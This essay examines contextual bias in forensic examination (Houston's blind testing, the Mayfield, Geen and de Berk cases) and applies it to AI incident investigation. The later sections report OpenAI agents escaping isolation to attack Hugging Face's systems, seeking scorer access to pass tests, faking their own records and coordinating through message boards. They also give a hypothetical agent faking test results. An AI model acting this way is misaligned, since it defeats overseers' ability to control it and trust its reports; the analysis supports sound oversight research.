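The case manager may have to pass on part of another laboratory's findings and withhold the rest. A DNA match between the window frame and the suspect should be withheld for the same reason as the confession. If the other laboratory treated the surface with a chemical that can fill gaps between ridges, the examiner needs to know that. A second fingerprint laboratory's opinion on the same print is a harder case. It may well be relevant to the print, because it is based on the same ridges. But it adds nothing for an examiner who has read those ridges properly, and an examiner who relies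 on it instead of reading them is reporting the other laboratory's conclusion as their own. The case manager should therefore withhold that opinion.

The blog post also raises an objection to the test, which is that context might make examiners more accurate even if it biases them. Statisticians often choose a biased method because its estimates are closer to the truth. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads one kilogram too heavy is more useful than one that is right on average but can be off by five kilograms either way.

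As in Thompson's criminalist's paradox, the problem arises when someone else uses the result. Someone who knows their scale reads a kilogram too heavy can subtract the kilogram, but a jury can't subtract the effect of a confession from a fingerprint report because it doesn't know how large that effect was.

### A second examiner who does not know the answer

A case manager can also hide one examiner's conclusion from another. In blind verification, the second examiner works on the same items without seeing the first examiner's notes or result. Houston's firearms section, which judges whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases, introduced this for selected cases in November 2015. The section's manager records both conclusions before the two examiners talk. If they disagree, they discuss their reasons, and if they still disagree, a third examiner works on the case independently.

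Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that examiners completed 40 blind verifications by the end of 2018. The two examiners initially disagreed in eight of them, and all eight pairs settled their differences without a third examiner. With so few cases, the underlying rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 9 to 36 per cent, and some of the disagreements may have been between "match" and "inconclusive". Managers also chose the cases and may have picked difficult ones. Still, a rate of one in five contrasts sharply with the experience of the FBI unit chief in the Mayfield case, who had never had to settle such a disagreement.

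The discussion afterwards is a weak point, because a junior examiner may give way to a senior one. Recording both conclusions before they talk at least preserves any disagreement. A court that hears only the agreed result won't learn that one examiner first reached a different conclusion.

A blind verifier can also repeat the first examiner's mistake without knowing about it, because the same misleading print may fool them both. Suppose each examiner declares a false match for one different-source pair in 100. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same pair once in 10,000. Now suppose the errors all come from the one pair in 50 that looks deceptively similar, and each examiner independently gets such a pair wrong half the time. Each is still wrong once in 100, but both are wrong about the same pair once in 200. Blind verification is worth doing because it removes the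 influence of the first examiner's answer, but it doesn't remove chance resemblances like the one that started the Mayfield error.

### Evidence line-ups

Examiners usually receive one reference sample, from the person the police suspect, so they know whom the police have in mind. In an evidence line-up, the case manager adds fillers, which are reference samples from people who could not have left the trace, and removes the names. The idea comes from eyewitness line-ups.

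Suppose the suspect is innocent and the examiner, trying too hard to find a match, wrongly sees one. If the lineup includes five fillers that resemble the trace as much as the suspect's sample does, the false match will be to the suspect only one time in six. The other five times, the case manager knows at once that the examiner has made a mistake, one that would probably have gone unnoticed in ordinary casework.

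But the fillers have to resemble the trace too. A database search produced Mayfield's name because his fingerprint happened to look like it. Five random prints would have looked nothing like the trace, so an examiner would have picked his out immediately. Other candidates from the search would have been better fillers, but nobody could have been sure that they were innocent. The method suits suspects whom the police found through other evidence, because they were not chosen for resembling the trace.

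Experimental support for evidence line-ups is thin. In Larry Miller's handwriting experiment, examiners given three suspects did far better than those given one, but the examiners given one had also heard an incriminating story, so the line-up can't explain the whole difference. A line-up of six also requires up to six comparisons instead of one, which is a serious burden for a laboratory with a backlog.

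### Test cases hidden in ordinary work

Accredited laboratories must test their examiners regularly, but examiners normally know when they are being tested and may take more care. In a 1977 national study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more mistakes on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. US military drug-testing laboratories have used disguised samples since the 1980s but have not published the results in scientific journals.

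Houston began with four fake toxicology cases in September 2015 and aimed for fake cases to make up 5 per cent of its work. A quality division, separate from the sections that do the testing, invents a suspect with an online name generator, reserves a real police case number and submits the request in the name of an officer who has agreed to take part. For fingerprints, five volunteers at a time have their prints added to the regional database under false names and then handle objects such as sunglasses or knives.

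Case managers make blind testing possible, because an examiner who could call the detective would soon find out that there was no case. They can also give the tests away by accident. One case manager, who didn't know which samples were tests, put several with nearly consecutive case numbers in the same rack, and the analyst spotted them. Staff who load the racks now know which samples are tests, but the case manager in the firearms section does not.

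Analysts who correctly report that a case is a test win a $10 gift card, and those who are wrong owe the director a dollar. From these reports, quality division staff learned that their handwriting was neater than a police officer's, so they began filling in forms with their non-dominant hand. A fingerprint specialist recognized another test because the volunteer had held a crowbar in an unnatural way. The table shows the results to the end of 2018. It excludes the 40 blind verifications because those examiners knew they were doing blind verifications.

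| Section | Test cases completed | Spotted by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| DNA | 16 | 0 |
| Phones, computers, audio and video | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 861 | 51 |

Analysts therefore reported spotting about 6 per cent of the tests, though they may have spotted more. The laboratory rated all 861 results satisfactory and traced the unexpected ones to its own test preparation. In one case, staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. The tests also exposed faults outside the analysis. In one test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drugs package, and the laboratory added a third check.

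A perfect score on 107 fingerprint tests is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent. Houston would have to judge about 2,000 different-source pairs without a mistake to show that its false match rate is no higher than the one implied by Thompson's estimate for fingerprint examiners. At the 2018 target of ten tests a month, that would take nearly 17 years, even if every test used a different-source pair. Most do not, because the volunteer's own prints are in the database. The tests seldom recreate the situation in which the FBI went wrong, where the true source was missing and a close lookalike was present.

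The tests also provide little evidence about contextual bias. The quality division tries to make the paperwork look ordinary, and nothing in the published procedures suggests that it plants misleading stories. A laboratory could use the same kind of test to check for bias by sending similar prints to different examiners, some with a false report of a confession. This would be a larger version of Dror and Charlton's covert experiments, using prints from known sources.

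### Inconclusive answers in Houston's firearms tests

The firearms section's later results depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases between December 2015 and June 2021. Each case contained several items, so the tests produced hundreds of comparisons. Its table leaves out items that staff had made unsuitable for comparison and a few whose source they could not establish afterwards.

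| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

Nobody matched a bullet or cartridge case to the wrong gun, which is the mistake most likely to convict an innocent person. But when the gun was the wrong one, examiners ruled it out only about a quarter of the time. Neuman and colleagues count an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound, and they deliberately made many of the comparisons hard, for instance by using two guns of the same class or brands that mark bullets poorly. Their headline figure is that examiners gave inconclusive answers in 40.3 per cent of the comparisons that had a definite answer, but they divided by all 558 comparisons, including 29 without one. The correct figure is 42.5 per cent.

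*Preliminary Results from a Blind Quality Control Program* (2022), a post on the same blog as the one about task relevance, criticises the study for treating "insufficient" and "unsuitable" for analysis as the ground truth for some items. Those labels describe an examiner's judgement of an item's quality. Ground truth ordinarily means whether the gun fired the bullet, which has an answer even when nobody can work it out.

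An inconclusive result was also modest evidence in the suspect's favour, because in these tests it was 2.4 times as common when the guns were different as when they were the same. A jury that hears "we could not tell" will probably not take it that way. The ratio may not hold for real cases, because it depends on how hard the laboratory made each kind of test and because comparisons from the same case are not independent. Dror makes a harsher claim about the field, citing an analysis which found that firearms examiners deliberately avoid reporting exclusions. Houston's figures fit that claim, but they also fit a rule that makes exclusion difficult when two guns have the same general features.

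### Adoption elsewhere

Official bodies have recommended these controls for years, but laboratories have been slower to adopt them. The National Academy of Sciences called for blind testing in its 2009 report. In 2015, the UK's Forensic Science Regulator urged laboratories to limit irrelevant information, and a council of US presidential advisers did the same a year later. Albright and colleagues say only that "some crime labs" restrict what examiners learn, and Neuman and colleagues knew of few laboratories that had introduced blind testing and published the results.

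The Dutch national police have a fingerprint examiner filter the case information that other examiners see. As *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes it, this examiner learns the context of the case, judges the quality of the print and decides how thoroughly to search the database. The software then shows the other examiners little more than a case number, a number for the print and the unit that entered it. Examiners also don't handle cases from their own region, so they are less likely to know the detectives or to have followed the crime in the local news. Because an examiner does the filtering, the police don't need a separate division of case managers, and the person filtering the information understands fingerprints.

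Another approach is to match precautions to risk, so that a laboratory can concentrate on the work where context could do most harm. A smudged fingerprint in a murder case would get a case manager and a blind verifier, while a routine blood alcohol reading from an instrument would need much less. Olckers and Hammatt (2021), in *Science serving justice*, report that Camilleri and colleagues developed and introduced a tool of this kind, which includes removing irrelevant case information.

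### Mistakes by the case manager

Critics of case management worry that the case manager will leave out something important. A case manager who doesn't know that a shoe was worn for six months after the crime, or doesn't see why it matters, may not mention it, and the examiner can't ask about a fact they have never heard of. The best protection is a standard list of relevant facts for each kind of examination, so that nobody has to notice that the delay matters in a particular case. Houston's request system partly does this by collecting task-relevant details from the officer at the start. Examiners also need to be able to ask for more, and the case manager should record each request and the reason for it. An examiner who finds a sole oddly worn can then ask how long after the crime the police collected the shoe, without learning anything about its owner.

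Case managers may also be biased, since they know the whole story, and the danger lies in the choice of what to test. In the Dutch procedure, crime scene investigators rate each print by its likely value as evidence, and examiners put more effort into the valuable ones. After an assault in an apartment, a print in blood on the hallway wall gets a more thorough search than a print on the inside of the apartment's door. That is sensible if the attacker left by the hallway. If he didn't, his print on the door gets the weaker search, and examiners are more likely to miss evidence against the theory of the case.

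A biased case manager does less damage than a biased examiner in one respect, because the untested print still exists and the defence can ask someone to test it. But a case manager passes evidence to several examiners, so they may also do more damage, since a careless remark to all of them could start a bias cascade. Standard written messages and a record of the items the case manager decided not to test both reduce this risk. Letting the defence see that record is probably the most useful safeguard, because the defence has the strongest reason to look for what the prosecution's theory left out.

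### Small laboratories

A laboratory with two examiners can't set up a client services division. The law review article acknowledges that smaller laboratories would find Houston's blind testing hard to copy, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that the testing takes at least two full-time staff. Apart from toxicology, the published costs look low. Fingerprint test materials cost $20 in 2018, compared with $6,060 for the tests the laboratory bought from outside. For toxicology, blood samples cost $28,901, compared with $1,765 for outside tests. These figures leave out wages, which are likely to be the main expense.

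The cheaper controls are more realistic for a small laboratory. Two examiners can act as case manager for each other, so that each reads the file only for cases the other will examine. This takes only the time needed to read a file, but if the laboratory has just two examiners, nobody in the building can then verify the result blind. Another laboratory can do that for fingerprints and DNA, because images and charts are easy to send. The Spanish police, for example, sent their fingerprint images to the FBI. Guns and bullets are harder to send. Houston has also given some of its blood samples to other laboratories for trials of blind testing, and laboratories could share the cost of blind testing by exchanging test cases.

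Staff shortages are worse in some countries. Olckers and Hammatt write that South Africa has too few independent, qualified forensic scientists to verify others' work, and that its national laboratory belongs to the same police service that investigates the crimes. A case manager in such a laboratory could still hide a confession from an examiner, but would find it harder to hide which result the police want.

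### Training and willpower

Some examiners think these controls are unnecessary because their training protects them, or because they can put the context out of their minds. Martin Leadbetter of the Fingerprint Society was an outspoken example. Albright and colleagues quote a forensic witness who told a court that his error rate was zero because everyone he had testified against had been convicted. Those convictions don't show that his testimony was correct, since some of the people convicted could have been innocent.

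Dror calls both beliefs fallacies. He argues that experience can increase bias, because experts rely more on expectations and pay attention more selectively. He also cites research suggesting that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. His claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices is too sweeping, given Langenburg's comparison of specialists with students. Still, training didn't make those specialists immune.

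The Madrid experiment is better evidence on whether willpower can overcome bias, because most of the examiners changed their conclusions despite instructions to ignore the background. Examiners who try to correct for a confession also have to guess how much it has influenced them, and they may overcorrect and miss a true match.

Blind tests could settle the matter for a particular laboratory, and Houston's experience suggests that examiners may accept them. Managers there told the staff in advance, promised to treat a failed test like any other quality problem and met almost no resistance. Analysts said the results gave them more confidence in court. These accounts come largely from people who run the programme, and because every result has been satisfactory, it isn't yet known how staff would react to a failure.

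Examiners might accept a case manager without first admitting that they are biased. CSAFE (2019) summarises a survey by Brett Gardner, Dror and two colleagues, who asked 183 analysts from several fields what information they considered relevant to their work. The analysts generally did not think they needed details about the suspect or the victim. If they are right, a laboratory could withhold those details without making the work harder, even for an examiner who is certain that knowing about a confession would not affect their judgement.

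## What counts as biasing context in an AI incident

Fingerprint examiners don't need a suspect's criminal record because their task is narrow. AI incident investigators have a broader task, so it is harder to say which information they don't need. Most of the forensic terms still apply.

### Trace, reference and context

In an AI incident, the trace is the saved transcript, the logs and the exact version of the model, with its settings and instructions. The suspected cause is the reference, because investigators compare it with the trace to see whether the two agree.

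Suppose an agent deleted a customer's folder after writing that the files "look like leftovers" and that it should clear them "so the checks pass". An investigator who suspects a vague instruction will notice the first phrase and see a misunderstanding, while one who suspects that training taught the model to game its checks will notice the second. Each can find support in the transcript for what they already suspected, as the FBI's examiner did in the print from Madrid.

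The test of task relevance also carries over. An investigator can ask whether a piece of information would change what they expect the transcript to contain, once they assume a particular cause. The agent's file permissions pass this test, because a failed command means something different if the agent had no right to run it. The reporter's confidence in a theory does not pass. Most kinds of context contain something that passes and something that fails:

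| Context | What helps in reading the record | What could bias the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter's theory | Which run failed, when, and what the reporter saw | The suspected cause |
| The model's later account of its behaviour | Usually nothing | The whole account |
| The model's reputation | Its version and known technical limits | A belief that it tends to cheat or lie |
| Labels on internal features | Which features were active, and what else activates them | The name that somebody gave the feature |
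| Press coverage | Usually nothing | The popular explanation |
| The team's preferred fix | Any change already made to the system | The wish for a cause that the fix would cure |

Reasoning that a model writes during the incident is part of the trace, but an explanation it gives later, when asked, is closer to a suspect's statement. The model usually has little to go on except the same transcript the reviewers have, so its explanation is more like another interpretation of that transcript. Because it is fluent and in the first person, it is easy to mistake for a memory.

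A model's reputation is harder to dismiss because it can be good evidence. If a model has cheated on one test in five, that is a reason to suspect cheating on the next. But this record should count only once, when somebody weighs all the evidence. If the person reading the transcript has already used it to decide what ambiguous lines mean, the review counts it twice, just as a court can count a confession twice if the forensic examiner knew about it.

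Features are patterns in a network's internal activity that tend to occur with a particular subject or behaviour. Researchers name them, often with the help of another model that looks at examples. An investigator who learns that a "deception" feature was active is therefore getting an interpretation as well as a measurement. The same feature might also respond to detective stories. To avoid this bias, investigators can look at the texts that activate a feature before they see its name.

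### Digital forensic examiners and one evidence file

The closest forensic evidence comes from digital forensic examiners, who work with files and logs, as AI incident reviewers do. For *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) recruited 53 examiners from eight countries. According to Criminal Legal News, they all analysed the same evidence file, which represented an ordinary workplace computer, in a scenario about a leak of confidential information. They had to work alone.

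The examiners received different contextual information, and the amount of evidence they found on the drive varied with it, according to a summary by Bowers (2021) in *Forensics*. They also agreed poorly with one another about what was there. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* calls the experiment the first designed specifically to explore both problems in digital forensics.

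Context's effect on what examiners found matters more for AI incidents than an effect on their conclusions would. A fingerprint examiner starts with a print that someone else has found, but a hard drive examiner has to find the relevant traces among thousands of files, so context can change which evidence is found before anyone interprets it. An investigator with a long transcript also has to search for the relevant evidence.

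The experiment is small. Even two equal groups would have had only 26 or 27 examiners each, and groups that small can differ by chance when individual examiners differ a lot. The volunteers also knew they were in a study. But the poor agreement is still a warning that two people may read the same log differently without any misleading context, and hiding the reporter's theory would not prevent that.

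Sunde and Dror, as quoted by The Justice Gap, say that people often see digital evidence as "objective and credible". Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias* lists their remedies, which include giving examiners only task-relevant context and testing them with fake cases. An AI company could adopt both, but the tests would need old incidents with known causes, which are scarce.

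### Ben Geen and the choice of incidents

People who review AI incidents often have to decide which events count as incidents, and having a suspect can bias that decision. Fingerprint examiners face no close equivalent, because they don't decide whether a crime took place.

A jury convicted Ben Geen, a nurse at Horton General Hospital in Banbury, England, of murdering two patients and seriously harming 15 others between December 2003 and February 2004. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2022), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, argue that suspicion of Geen shaped the list of his supposed crimes. Richard Gill had worked for Geen's defence, mostly unpaid, and believes Geen is innocent, so this is one side's account. The conviction still stood when they wrote.

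On 5 February 2004 two patients collapsed unexpectedly. Some of Geen's colleagues already called him "Ben Allitt" behind his back, after a nurse notorious for killing patients. Over the following weekend, a hospital team reviewed the records of more than 30 emergency department patients treated during his shifts and passed 18 cases to the police. The team had access to about 4,000 records but did not look at what had happened when he was not working. Staff had thought the events normal at the time, although the last two had surprised some of them.

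The number of collapses depended on who counted them. The head nurse's chart, which the jury saw, listed seven collapses of the relevant kinds in December 2003 and five in December 2002. A later public inquiry counted six and five. The hospital's archived records show four in each month.

Staff also had to sort each collapse into a category. Breathing failure alone is normally about a fifth as common as failure of the heart and lungs together, but that winter 8 of the 13 recorded cases were in the rarer category. The prosecution argued that Geen had caused extra cases. The total was normal for the season, however, so Gill and colleagues suspect that people classified ambiguous collapses differently once they were worried about him.

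Their argument has a gap. They estimate that about 30 patients collapsed in those months, so about 12 collapsed while Geen was absent. If collapses came evenly round the clock, he would have had to work about 100 hours a week to be present at 18 of the 30 by chance. He did work double shifts and may have worked the busiest hours, and the counts of 18 and 30 may use different definitions of a collapse. Nobody gave the jury his working hours, so it could not judge whether chance explained his presence. Geen was also carrying a syringe that had held a muscle relaxant when the police arrested him. The flawed count makes the apparent pattern of collapses much weaker evidence against him, but it does not establish that he was innocent.

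A Dutch court acquitted the nurse Lucia de Berk in 2010, after another court had sentenced her to life imprisonment. The hospital's figures had included an incident attributed to her, which was no longer classed as an incident once it emerged that she had been on holiday at the time. Several medical experts had also said explicitly that they found events suspicious because she was present at so many of them.

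In Geen's case, the statistician Jane Hutton and the physiologist David Denison recommended that medical experts judge whether each event was suspicious without knowing whether Geen had been there. The judge did not let Hutton or Denison testify in person and told the jury that their evidence was only common sense.

In AI incident review, the choice of transcripts can introduce the same bias. Suppose a company suspects the second version of its coding agent of faking test results. An engineer reads 1,000 transcripts from that version and finds 20 clear cases and 40 doubtful ones, such as a summary that reports success although one test crashed. Because the engineer expects fakery, they count half of the doubtful cases, for a total of 40. If the first version produced exactly the same mixture, an engineer reading its transcripts without suspicion might count only a quarter of the doubtful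 cases, for a total of 30. The second version would then appear to fake results a third more often than the first, even though their behavior was the same.

If nobody reads the first version's transcripts, the company has nothing to compare its 40 cases with, as happened at Horton. Following Hutton and Denison's advice would mean defining in advance what counts as a faked result, mixing transcripts from both versions, and then having someone judge them without knowing which version wrote each one.

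### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed were unusually open about their methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own summary. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day in August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because they worked as one team, METR's and Redwood's findings do not independently confirm each other.

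#### What the investigators knew at the start

OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, six days before the main attack, because its agents' traffic had brought down an internal server that supplied them with software. Its staff dealt with the vulnerability that the agents had exploited, switched to a fresh copy of the server and let testing resume on 7 July. By the next evening, agents were leaving messages for one another on the new server.

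OpenAI's repair was a sensible response to a faulty server, but it did little about agents that looked for ways around their tests. It also erased the messages the agents had left, which were part of the trace. In its technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

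The outside team started on 29 July, when a public explanation already existed. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets to pass a test. Early accounts also put the number of attacking agents at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The team then interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about how the company had put the data together and what they thought of the agents' behaviour. How the data was put together is task-relevant, because nobody can interpret a set of transcripts without knowing who chose them and how. The researchers' impressions were another team's conclusions about the same evidence, and a case manager would have withheld them until the outside team had recorded its own.

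Some of the context was in the terms used. OpenAI called the main model its "highly-persistent internal model", and the outside team adopted the name. Anyone who sees "highly persistent" above a transcript has part of an explanation before reading the first line. OpenAI also asked the team to consider whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair and had a plausible answer, but OpenAI had an interest in it because the test came from outside the company.

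#### How independent the outside team was

The team took no payment and published lengthy criticisms of its own work, but it depended heavily on OpenAI. It worked on the company's premises for six days, on dates and questions the company had agreed to, using transcripts the company supplied. It also used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

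Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreement between the two reports is weak confirmation because both relied on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI says the outside team's assessment informed its own analysis. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

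#### Which transcripts they read

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more. It found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Transcripts selected this way can show what attackers did but not how common attacks were, for the same reason that the Horton team's dossier could not show how often patients collapsed when Geen was absent.

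To check how complete the set of transcripts was, the team drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The team reported this as a limitation, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by the simpler rule that the agent had used the main message board that week. Together, the two overlapping sets held about 1,300 transcripts. When the team repeated its check, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for nearly all the others.

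With the additional transcripts, the team discovered that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, which a search of the smaller set had missed. The team also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name. The investigators had taken it for a stage in a joint project.

The simpler rule was also fairer, because it included about 500 agents that had used the board without joining the attack. But it left out every agent that never used the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Those missing agents are needed to check one suggested cause. Wijk and colleagues say that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which is plausible, since many agents wrote as much. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. A direct check would compare the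 share of impossible tasks among agents that used the board with the share among those that did not.

#### How they read them

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the team had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on that model. The investigators found that these AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted harmful code with an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to check the account, replied that the first may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the step.

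An agent's transcript may contain thousands of lines justifying the agent's actions, which can bias a reviewer in a way that a fingerprint can't. The team could not read enough itself to correct for this bias. It expects that other errors remain, and it could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it, though it noticed no such case.

The team's definition of a behaviour also changed how often it appeared to happen. Under strict criteria, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which included some other kinds of interference with the scoring, and came to about 50 per cent.

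#### How they tested rival motives

The outside team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer, the program that grades them, operated, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. To examine the agents' motives, the team had AI analysts review the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one motive.

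| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures barely distinguish the two main motives. When the analysts had to name a single primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators warn that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. They did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

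The hundred agents were not independent witnesses either, because they had been reading the same message board. An agent that repeated a reason it had just read there would add to the count without adding much evidence. The hundred had also joined late, and their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the search for access.

Better evidence is that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answer for any task. They didn't use this method because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got their answers. A stolen list of answers would therefore have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer would have been valuable. This argument doesn't depend on how an AI analyst sorted ambiguous sentences, and it makes the team's conclusion fairly convincing.

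To its credit, the team did not simply confirm the first public theory. But under both theories, the agents attacked to pass a test, and neither explains why they would go so far. The Decoder reports that METR had called in July for independent investigations to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs. In this case the agreed scope excluded training, and the period under review began on 26 June. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. So the outside team could not check the explanation that matters most for preventing a repeat.

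### Where the analogy fails

A laboratory can withhold a suspect's fingerprint until the examiner is ready for it, but a case manager cannot do the same with the possible causes of an AI failure. Nobody has a complete list of them, and investigators think of new theories as they read. An incident may also have several causes. In the Hugging Face incident, impossible tasks, a shared server and the agents' training may all have contributed, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

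Investigators also need more context than fingerprint examiners do, and too little can mislead them as badly as too much. When Geen's lawyers first asked Gill to analyse hospital statistics, he tried to stay objective by not learning about the rest of the case. He later decided that he had fallen into a trap, because he had answered the lawyers' question without knowing whether it was meaningful. In the de Berk case, Henk Elffers trusted the hospital's figures and calculated a 1 in 342 million chance that an innocent nurse would be present at so many incidents. His calculation contained a mathematical error, and the hospital's figures were also wrong.

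Task relevance resolves part of this difficulty. Gill and Elffers needed to know who had compiled the data, from which records and with what definition of an incident, but not that colleagues thought the nurse strange. The same distinction works for AI incidents in principle, though reviewers often get both kinds of information in one conversation, as the outside team did when it talked to OpenAI's researchers.

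AI investigators, unlike most forensic examiners, also usually decide for themselves what to collect. An investigator who finds a gap can go back for more data, and the outside team's findings improved each time it went back. But an investigator can also stop looking as soon as the transcripts agree with the theory. A record of the first reading would not reveal this, so the record would have to include the searches as well.

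The most important difference from forensic science is that investigators can often run a model again with one thing changed and see whether it still misbehaves, whereas a crime can't be repeated. Such a counterfactual rerun can disprove an investigator's favourite theory, however they read the transcript. It requires the same model, tools and instructions, and someone still has to choose which change to try. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the outside team from testing any of its explanations on the model that had done most of the damage.

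## Hiding the reporter's theory from AI investigators

AI agents now do part of the work of investigating incidents, as they did for the outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack. An agent's knowledge of an incident comes from what its model learned in training and from its context, which is the text that the surrounding software supplies (instructions, files and the output of tools). This makes it much easier to withhold information from an agent than from a person. A forensic case manager can't stop an examiner from hearing about a confession on the radio, but software can give one agent a bug report, give another the same report without the sentence that names a suspected cause, and save an exact copy of what each received.

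The effect of a theory is also easier to measure in AI investigators than in people. People can't choose to forget a theory they have heard, so researchers who test fingerprint examiners wait years before showing them the same prints again. A company can run the same model twice on the same evidence, once with the reporter's theory and once without it.

The separation fails if the agent can learn the reporter's theory another way. It may open the original ticket in the company's database or find press coverage on the web, and even the name of an evidence folder can reveal the suspected cause.

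### Agents that settle on one explanation

AI investigators can fixate on a theory even when no reporter has suggested one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 48,000 simulated diagnoses of faults in cloud software, using recordings from two test systems. In each run, a model received automatic alerts caused by a single fault and ranked three possible causes by likelihood. In some runs, it first explored a map of the system with simple tools.

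The researchers read 170 of the outputs to list sixteen reasoning failures, then had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. One of the sixteen is anchoring, which means settling early on one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives. Runs with anchoring reached a correct diagnosis less often than runs without it, by at least 15 percentage points. The same was true of three other failures, including a failure to revise claims that later evidence contradicted.

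This is only an association, and it could arise even if anchoring did no harm, because models may anchor more often on hard faults. Suppose models diagnose 50 per cent of easy faults and 10 per cent of hard ones, whether or not they anchor, but anchor on 20 per cent of the easy faults and 60 per cent of the hard ones. With 100 faults of each kind, they would be right in 16 of the 80 runs with anchoring (20 per cent) and in 44 of the 120 runs without it (37 per cent), a gap of 17 points.

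The same experiment also shows that such associations can be misleading. Runs in which a model relied on weak evidence were correct more often than other runs. Riddell and colleagues explain that the models had to name three causes even when they had only one good idea, so a run could contain a correct first answer and two poorly supported others.

The experiment used open models, which companies can run on their own machines, with between 3 and 104 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The best score for naming both the faulty component and the type of fault within three guesses was only 36 per cent on the simpler system and 9 per cent on the other, and some small models did worse than random guessing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often the strongest current models anchor. It also did not compare prompts with and without somebody else's theory,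 so it doesn't show how a reporter's suspicion would affect the models.

### One analyst for the reporter's theory

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates faults in driverless mining trucks. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates the trucks. Investigations there often start from a short ticket that gives an approximate time and sometimes a suspected cause. In early trials, a single AI agent tended to adopt the cause the ticket suggested.

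An intake agent, acting much like a case manager, therefore saves any suspected cause separately and rewrites the rest of the ticket as a neutral description of the symptoms. Ordinary software picks unusual signals and log messages out of the truck's recording, which can be several gigabytes, and another agent condenses them into a timeline.

Up to five analysts then work on the incident in separate sessions, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 5. Four of them receive the neutral description and the timeline but not the theory:

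- The structured analyst builds a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back through the conditions that could have produced it.
- The creative analyst uses looser techniques, such as asking "why" five times in a row.
- The code analyst follows messages and function calls through the program.
- The regression analyst looks for recent code changes that could have introduced the fault.

Only the seed evaluator receives the reporter's theory, and it runs only if the ticket contains one. It has to look for evidence against the theory as well as for it. Another agent merges hypotheses that describe the same cause, and a fixed formula ranks them, giving extra credit to those that several analysts reached.

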